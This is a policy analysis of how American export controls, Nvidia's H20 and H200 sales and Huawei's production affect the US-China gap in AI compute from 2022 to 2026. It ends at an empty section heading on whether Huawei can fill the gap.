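The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset of large machines, put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent. The two sources differ in what they cover, so China's share may not have fallen.

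Estimates of new chips show a much bigger American lead than estimates of total stock do, partly because China's stock includes American chips that it bought legally or smuggled in. A country that falls behind in new chips soon falls behind in its stock as well, because sales are growing quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power sold so far.

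### Scenarios for Blackwell and H200 sales

In October 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank whose production estimate Feith cites, calculated the effect in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It expected chips designed by American companies and made in 2026 to equal 6.89 million B300s, or 26.1 million H100s, with American customers getting three-quarters of those not sold to China. Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get the equivalent of about 5.17 million B300s, 31 times as much as China.

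IFP then varied how many American chips reached China, and whether chipmakers could expand production for Chinese buyers without taking chips from anyone else.

| Scenario for 2026 | American lead if supply can expand | American lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
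| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chip designers sell heavily to China | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

Small changes in China's figure shift the ratio a lot because that figure is so low. Smuggling 4 per cent of American output to China would barely reduce American compute, but it would cut the lead from 31 times to under 12. IFP's estimate for China, 167,000, is the average of two forecasts of Huawei's output, plus half as much again for other Chinese designers. One forecast was 2.6 times the other. Using only the lower one would have given a lead of about 56 times, and using only the higher one about 22. Any of these is a very large lead, but the precise figure of 31 doesn't deserve much weight.

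For 2026, fixed chip supply looks like the better assumption. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, found in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that production had become a limit on how fast companies could add compute, since new factories take years to build. If supply is fixed, a sale to China raises China's total computing power and lowers America's, because both countries' chips need the same memory and packaging capacity.

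IFP repeated the exercise for the H200 that December, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 gives about 70 per cent as much training performance per dollar as the B300, so IFP assumed that the same Chinese spending would buy 70 per cent as much compute. Without exports or smuggling, IFP estimated the American lead in new compute at 21 to 49 times, depending on how far developers use Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to 1.3 to 4.0 times if everyone uses 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.1 to 6.7 times if American developers can make full use of 4-bit.

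Nvidia advertises a much wider gap between the two generations, claiming that its Blackwell systems are 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP divided that by 2 because few developers yet used the 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because the H200s in Nvidia's comparison had poor networking, and by 2.5 because an H200 costs less. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. For large models that have to answer quickly, industry experts told IFP the figure was more like 2.5 to 5. The H200 is older, as Sacks implied by calling it "lagging", but a Chinese developer with enough money could make up much of the difference by buying more of them.

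Using these scenarios to settle the argument with Huang is problematic because they assume, without testing, that American chips would not displace Chinese ones. IFP counted every American chip as an addition to China's total, on the grounds that Chinese makers could not meet demand at home. That judgement needs support from evidence about Huawei's output.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire took the performance of future chips from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and estimated Huawei's production in a middle case and a deliberately generous one. In the generous case, Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Its computing output still falls relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips improve much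 faster. The Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, has a lower rated processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C.

In December 2025, McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate. Nine months later, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimated in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei had made that many in 2025. His figure for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases.

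| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 (from the two forecasts it averaged) | not stated | 1.4% to 3.7% |
| McGuire, December 2025, middle case | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, generous case | 2 million | 4% to 5% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Some analysts had therefore badly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make, which supports Huang's claim that people in Washington underrate the company. But Nvidia's output grew too, so Huawei's remained a small fraction of it, about 4%.

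Many of those Huawei chips were also less Chinese than they look. In 2023 and 2024 a front company got TSMC to make nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei. They were worth about a million H100s in computing power, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Chinese companies also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and its breakdown of the year's 1.5 million chips shows how much depends on memory:

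- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

The slower memory does little harm when a model processes a prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It does more harm when the model generates the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly and is idle much of the time. Huawei sells the 750,000 chips mainly for processing prompts.

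Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even that would require CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to expand its production of this memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times.

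The 1 per cent figure is probably too low as a forecast. It leaves out smuggled memory and all chips that use slower memory, and those chips make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips, but a memory shortage could lead the company to change its plans.

Epoch AI also modelled a much more optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. Most of it would presumably go to Chinese customers. Still, Clayton and his co-authors argued that a supplier with a tenth of the market can weaken a dominant seller's hold on smaller countries, so Huawei could have considerable influence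 abroad long before it caught up with Nvidia.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. The forecasters chose this assumption to match forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The 11 per cent measures compute by the electricity it uses, which overstates China's share because Chinese systems need more power for the same work. IFP found that the best Blackwell servers did 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's 384-chip system.

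Chinese chip production is also growing too slowly to raise the country's share of the world's compute, since world sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's chip count rose 1.9-fold in 2026, and Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory, an 18-fold increase in four years, works out to about twofold a year. World growth may slow, because it depends on American companies continuing to raise their spending at an extraordinary pace. If it doesn't slow, China would also need to import chips or rent them abroad to raise its share.

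Another objection is that all these estimates count the wrong thing. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that analysts should judge Huawei by its whole systems, which join large numbers of mediocre chips with fast optical links. Connecting chips doesn't add to a country's total computing power, but it affects how much of the chips' rated performance a developer can use on one job. In Huawei's 384-chip system, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Epoch AI says this won't be possible in the 8,192-chip version due at the end of 2026, where distant chips have to share links that may get congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well this works.

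Training one leading model takes one large system, so the argument about systems matters most for the best Chinese developers. They have had mixed results with Chinese chips so far. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips were about as fast as an Ascend 950, the cluster had the rated computing power of about 25,000 H100s, which is modest by American standards but clearly enough to train a large model.

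Better software could improve Huawei's position even if Huawei made no more chips. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, especially while they have few alternatives. This is the strongest version of Huang's warning. IFP replies that the Chinese government will make developers work on Huawei's software whatever chips the United States sells, and that better software is of little use without chips to run it on.

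Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's official exports, so it isn't evidence that the pause led Huawei to make more chips.

### What one quarter of sales added

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Converting those sales into computing power requires a price per chip. The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* gives around $27,000. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reports about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight, which is nearly the same price per chip at seven yuan to the dollar. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200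 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* gives a higher estimate of $30,000 to $40,000.

At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 69,000 to 96,000 H200s. Each counts as one H100-equivalent. The total would be lower if some of the money paid for networking equipment or for weaker Hopper chips. The net addition to China's compute is the number of chips sold multiplied by one minus displacement:

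| Displacement | Net addition at $35,000 a chip (H100-equivalents) | Net addition at $25,000 a chip (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69,000 | 96,000 |
| 50% | 34,500 | 48,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

These sales are small for Nvidia. Its worldwide revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). China's $2.4 billion was about 2.2 per cent of the data-centre figure. China's share of the computing power was smaller still, because older chips deliver less computing power per dollar. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents a year, China's 69,000 to 96,000 is between 1.2 and 1.7 per cent of an average quarter's output.

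For China, the same chips would have been a large addition. Huawei's estimated total for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 220,000 a quarter. With no displacement, the H200s would have added 31 to 44 per cent to that quarterly average. Their computing power also roughly matches that of Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the data centre has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion to build and equip.

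The sales were nevertheless far below what the hawks had modelled. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make on its own in a year until 2028 or 2029. That is 750,000 a quarter, roughly ten times what Nvidia sold. IFP's lowest scenario for B30A sales assumed China would take 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output. For the American lead to collapse as these scenarios describe, sales would have to be much larger, and both governments would have to allow them. Nvidia could supply some of the chips quickly, since it had an estimated 500,000 H200s in stock, made mainly for China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. Those would equal more than half of Huawei's output for 2026.

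In 2026, American chip sales probably displaced almost no Chinese ones. They could fully displace Chinese sales only if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell or idle capacity to make more, and it is short of memory. According to The Daily Star, Beijing's regulators were also deciding how many Chinese chips each customer would have to buy alongside its H200s, a rule that would give a Chinese chipmaker an order with every American sale.

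The calculation leaves out two things that favour selling. First, some buyers would otherwise have bought smuggled Nvidia chips, since the legal price is about 15 per cent below the grey-market price, according to BNN Bloomberg. A legal H200 that replaces a smuggled one gives China no extra compute, but the formula counts it as an addition because it did not replace a rival's product. Second, the calculation covers only one quarter, so it misses any later fall in Huawei's investment, though Huawei probably would not lose much revenue as long as it sells everything it makes.

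### Whether a compute gap becomes a capability gap

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would lead one to expect. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that, on 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

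This is surprising, as a rough calculation shows. McGuire reports that the compute used to train the leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if compute alone decided how good a model was, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about 16 months behind. A three-month lag would mean the rival had 1.4 times as much compute, and a lag of six to seven months would mean it had about 2.2 times as much.

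National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the companies building the leading models do not hold most of the world's AI compute. Much of America's stock runs other companies' products, and several competing developers split the rest. If a Chinese company concentrated its chips on training, the gap between it and a particular American rival could be much smaller than sevenfold.

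Compute may also matter less than Feith and McGuire think. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders, so it trailed Kimi by about three months. Amazon is one of five companies that together hold an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, yet it did not lead in open-weight models. Methods also spread quickly between companies that publish their research. If this explains most of the short lag, selling H200s does less harm, and withholding them achieves less, than the hawks think.

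The other explanation is that Chinese developers get help from American compute that the totals don't include. They can rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate of smuggled compute. They can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, as Feith complains. If this explanation is right, compute matters a great deal, and the lag is short because the controls cover chips entering China but not these other routes.

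The wider gap in cybersecurity could be a sign of copying, if training on copied answers improves general skills more than specialised ones, but the evidence is weak because the two measurements use different tests and dates. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should provide better evidence. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on rented chips, and the rule really stops them, their lag should grow over the following year or two. If the lag stays at about three months, then probably either computing power matters less than the case for withholding requires, or copying is the main thing keeping Chinese developers close.

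Benchmarks of the best public models also miss some of the benefits of compute, including any lead American companies have in unreleased models and the number of customers a company can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and free models account for some of that difference. But a company short of chips can train one excellent model and still lack the capacity to run it for millions of paying users, so a shortage of compute may reduce Chinese companies' sales more than it reduces the quality of their best models.

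## The record of sales to China, 2022 to 2026

How many Huawei chips an American sale displaces depends on what Chinese companies do when Nvidia's chips are on offer and when they aren't. Washington has now tried it both ways. From October 2022 it allowed only weakened chips, in April 2025 it banned the last of these, three months later it allowed that chip again, and in January 2026 it offered a much better one. Nvidia's own results show that sales followed American policy only loosely:

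| Quarter ended | What Washington allowed | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China | Share of its data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20, until 9 April | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| July 2025 | H20 banned, then licensed from July | none | 0% |
| October 2025 | H20 with a licence | about $50 million | 0.1% |
| July 2026 | H200 with a licence | under $0.9 billion | under 1% |
| October 2026 | H200 with a licence | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

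Nvidia sold more H20s in the weeks before the ban than H200s in either of the last two quarters, although the H200 is far more powerful and the U.S. government had approved the buyers.

### Weaker chips and a falling share

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He called the export controls a failure. Opponents of the controls had predicted a decline like this because they expected Chinese companies to replace the American supply that Washington restricted.

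Yet Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. Those totals include gaming chips, but Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by only about $2 billion worldwide in that time, so most of the increase must have come from AI. If Huang's percentages are right, Nvidia lost share because the market grew faster than its sales.

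Huang's 50 per cent also looks too low as a share of revenue. If Nvidia's $17.1 billion was half the market, its rivals together sold about as much. Yet Huawei, the largest Chinese rival, earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in all of 2025, according to press reports. Huang may have been counting chips instead of revenue, or allowing for the sales that Washington had just stopped.

These years were a poor test of withholding, because Nvidia never stopped selling chips to China. After the first controls, it designed the H800 for China, a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly but did ordinary AI arithmetic just as fast. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China for most of a year, which weakens the argument that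 DeepSeek proves withholding failed.

The record of sales to China from 2022 to 2026 isn't a fair test of selling either, because Chinese buyers had watched Washington ban one chip after another and had good reason to expect that the next one would be banned too.

### The H20 ban

The April 2025 ban was the first time Washington cut off Nvidia's main AI chip for China without leaving a weaker one on sale. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and parts it no longer expected to use. It said it was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

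Few other customers wanted a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China. In the following quarter, Nvidia made about $650 million of H20 sales that the restrictions did not cover, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge (NVIDIA, 2025). It sold none to customers based in China, but its total revenue still rose by 6 per cent, to $46.7 billion.

Huang warned investors that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News. People who favoured the ban expected it to leave Chinese companies short of chips for running their models, the task the H20 did best. The administration dropped the ban after three months, too soon to test either prediction. Huawei couldn't have built a factory in that time, and its customers still had the H20s they had bought before April.

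### Sales resume, but the buyers stay away

In mid-July 2025 the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell the Chinese enough that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that resuming sales was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

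Lutnick was stating the lock-in argument bluntly, and Chinese officials heard him too. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. In August, officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that some senior officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. It was a mistake to say on television that the goal was dependence, though the remarks may have affected the timing more than the policy, since Beijing had been promoting domestic chips for years.

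The Trump administration had meanwhile agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from them. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licences. The August deal also weakened the security argument for April's ban on the H20, because a payment to the US Treasury would not reduce any danger the chip posed in China.

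Nvidia's H20 sales produced hardly any revenue to share. Fortune (2025) reported in August that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received licences. Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million, and a 15 per cent share of that is $7.5 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, large orders never came because of geopolitics and an increasingly competitive Chinese market.

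Huang's side and the hawks had both expected Chinese developers to start buying the chips again once they were on sale, which is why the hawks objected. Beijing told the developers to avoid the chips, a possibility both sides had underestimated.

Supporters of selling can attribute China's refusal of the H20 to the chip's weakness. It has only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would have by refusing a good chip. If Beijing was only waiting for a better chip, a more powerful one should have sold well.

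### The H200 offer

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with 25 per cent of the sales revenue going to the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Bloomberg's analysts thought China might buy $10 billion of H200s a year. McGuire had calculated how much 3 million of them would help Chinese AI in 2026, and Sacks hoped the sales would take business from Huawei.

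The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 attached several conditions to each licence:

- Nvidia had to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them.
- The computing power of the H200s shipped to China could not exceed half that of the H200s sold to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.
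- The buyer had to have security procedures against unauthorised use, and could not use the chips for military purposes.

The first condition is in tension with what Nvidia tells its investors about supply. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Nvidia could meet the condition while selling H200s it had already made, but a large new production run would be harder to justify because it would need memory that could go into newer chips for American customers.

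The volume ceiling is tied to American customers' purchases of an ageing chip, and those customers are moving to newer ones. The ceiling stops rising when they stop buying the older chip, so the rule would eventually have limited Chinese sales even if nobody in Washington changed it.

The 25 per cent charge was an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States, where the government taxed them, before going to China. This arrangement got around the ban on taxing exports. If the tariff applied to the full selling price, it would have raised about $600 million on the October quarter's sales.

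The tariff also made the business less attractive to Nvidia. Kress said in August that the Chinese shipments were lowering the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The tariff alone could explain that. A chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75 per cent, which was Nvidia's average that quarter. A $25 tariff cuts the margin to 50 per cent unless the buyer pays more.

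### How Beijing rationed the chips

Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, but the summit did not open the Chinese market. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible.

The chips began to arrive in August under Chinese licences, issued in addition to the American ones. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, explains that Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. In September, Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia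 Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, still described the shipments as small and tightly controlled.

By early November, Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The first figure fits the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which at $25,000 to $35,000 a chip would buy about 10,000 chips each for seven to ten companies.

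At the same prices, the 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong still belonged to Nvidia or its partners, or the count is too high. Unsold stock is the more likely explanation, because Nvidia was earlier estimated to hold 500,000 H200s made mainly for China.

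In either case, Beijing's limit kept sales far below what Washington allowed. At up to 100,000 chips each, ten companies could have bought as many as a million, but they got roughly a tenth of that.

Beijing seems to have given its best developers enough chips to be useful while keeping most of the market for Chinese suppliers. This weakens the argument that H200 sales take customers from Huawei.

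But it's also awkward for the hawks. If H200s were as valuable to China as Pottinger and Amodei think, it is strange that Beijing held up the sales and left several hundred thousand of the chips in warehouses an hour from Shenzhen. Chinese officials apparently thought that protecting the domestic chip industry mattered more than the extra computing power. They could be wrong, and Chinese AI companies, which have complained for years about a shortage of chips, probably think they are. Beijing may also have been hoping for Blackwell chips, or counting on what its companies could rent abroad or smuggle in.

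### The halt in November 2026

Nvidia's H200 sales to China were growing when the company stopped them. In the quarter to July, they were less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they were $2.4 billion, at least 2.7 times as much. Four quarters at that level would have totalled $9.6 billion, close to what Bloomberg's analysts had forecast.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors for the first time that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that the company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. The forecast alone would have been weak evidence that sales would stop, because the company had also left them out in August and then sold $2.4 billion.

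Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits and the low margins are both possible explanations, since the limits meant that more chips would have had to wait in Hong Kong. But the timing suggests that politics in Washington mattered at least as much. Huang had resigned five days earlier over his affairs, including the one with the former Megaspeed executive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day as the halt, and that new American export rules had come out the day before. Those rules did not cancel the H200 licences.

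The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia's compliance teams now report directly to the new committee. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, warned that it could lead to "self-imposed restrictions" (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026). Nvidia's halt in AI chip sales to China already looks like such a restriction, since Washington still allowed them.

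Huang was back within a week. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after information from senior US officials satisfied it that there was no national security risk. Trump had pressed for his return. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) says Trump owns $11 million to $55 million of Nvidia stock. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of putting his own finances ahead of national security. The White House said outside institutions manage Trump's investments independently.

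His return does not seem to have restarted the shipments. Huang defended selling to China in his statement to lawmakers on 1 December, but ABC News' account of the statement mentions the halt and not a resumption. Nvidia had not announced a resumption by early December.

The halt costs Nvidia little, and for now the company doesn't need Chinese customers to pay for its next chip. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include all its research. Its revenue had doubled in a year and beat the company's forecast by $7.8 billion, with less than a third of that excess coming from China.

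### Huawei's revenue

If American restrictions are giving Huawei the Chinese market, Huawei's sales should be rising. According to press reports, its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach $12 billion in 2026, a rise of 60 per cent. That $12 billion is at least three and a half times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the two quarters to October 2026. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's Chinese revenue from all its products was more than twice Huawei's AI chip revenue for 2025.

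Still, Huawei's $12 billion is only about a quarter of the $50 billion market Huang says Nvidia has lost, and the total is well under a third even with Nvidia's licensed sales added. Other Chinese chip designers supply some of the rest, and Chinese companies smuggle in some chips and rent others abroad. Some of the demand has probably gone unmet, which is what the hawks want.

The comparison in dollars understates how much Huawei supplies, because its chips are cheap. At $27,000 each, it would cost about $24 billion to buy enough H200s to match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Even by that measure, Huawei supplies less than half of the market, which Huang put at $50 billion.

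Huawei's prices may be falling too. Dividing its revenue by Epoch AI's estimates of its output gives about $9,400 a chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The calculation is rough, because Huawei uses some of its chips itself and sells some in a later year than it makes them. But half of the 2026 chips use slower, cheaper memory, so one would expect a lower average price.

The revenue figures don't show who caused Huawei's growth. For most of 2025 and 2026, Washington was willing to license either the H20 or the H200, while Beijing discouraged or restricted purchases of both. If Huawei gained customers because Nvidia was absent, Beijing was responsible for much of that absence.

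### What share of the market Washington controls

A new Nvidia chip can legally reach a Chinese data centre only if Washington licenses it, Beijing allows it in and Nvidia ships it. Since April 2025, each of the three has stopped sales or kept them very low at least once. American policy therefore sets an upper limit on Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Washington can cut that share to zero by itself, as it did in April 2025, but raising it again also depends on Beijing and Nvidia.

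Washington relaxed its rules twice between July 2025 and November 2026, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market stayed close to zero for most of that time. This matters for the case for selling, which blames overly strict American rules for Nvidia's lost share. Huang answers that the earlier controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American chips. He may be right, but that would be an argument against having imposed the controls in 2022, and it gives much less reason to expect that relaxing them now would win the market back.

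Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before they were imposed and would have pushed Nvidia out anyway. China did set up its national semiconductor investment fund in 2014. But a government can want a domestic industry without turning away the best foreign product, and Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips freely for years after the fund was created. The question can't be settled because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

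The closest thing to one may be the ordinary processors that Intel and AMD make for personal computers and servers, most of which Washington has let China buy. Beijing has tried to replace these too. In late 2023 it issued guidelines to phase them out of government computers, and it has told state-owned companies to replace foreign software. But private Chinese customers kept buying the processors, and Intel still made 29 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024.

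This comparison suggests that Nvidia would have lost its government customers in China whatever Washington did, but might have kept private ones such as ByteDance and Tencent for much longer. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing cares more about AI chips than about office computers, and its guidelines came after Washington had already cut Huawei off from American technology. Private companies could also choose Intel more easily, because no official was deciding case by case how many of its processors they could import.

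## Whose chips, clouds and models other countries use

Most governments have no AI chip industry to protect, so they have less reason than Beijing to turn American chips away. The technology their companies and ministries use is therefore a better guide than China's purchases to how American and Chinese products compete. But the data are patchy. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei publishes how many AI chips it sells in each country, the most useful survey of foreign data centres ends in 2024, and counts of model use soon go out of date.

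### Chips: American sales and Huawei's bids

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. Most projects published few technical details, and a company with Huawei chips may have chosen not to disclose them, so the American share in 2024 was probably a little below 100 per cent.

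Since then, Huawei's efforts abroad have mostly been bids and talks. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a project using Huawei's Ascend chips, and Sacks said Washington had eased its chip rules "just in time". Malaysian officials withdrew the announcement within a day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Huawei tried harder to get its AI chips used abroad in 2026. In June it was considering deploying them in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. In August it offered to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 2,008 Ascend chips, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

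By September Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei again, this time for a national AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), but had not signed anything. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Two weeks later, Huawei shelved its global rollout of AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said Huawei had no plan for now to expand fully overseas, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

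TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began offering its chips for rent to customers abroad on 30 November, but it names no customers and does not say where the chips are. If they are in China, a foreign company can use them without Huawei exporting any, and Huawei can cut off its access at any time. AI Frontiers recommends a similar arrangement for American chips.

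### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

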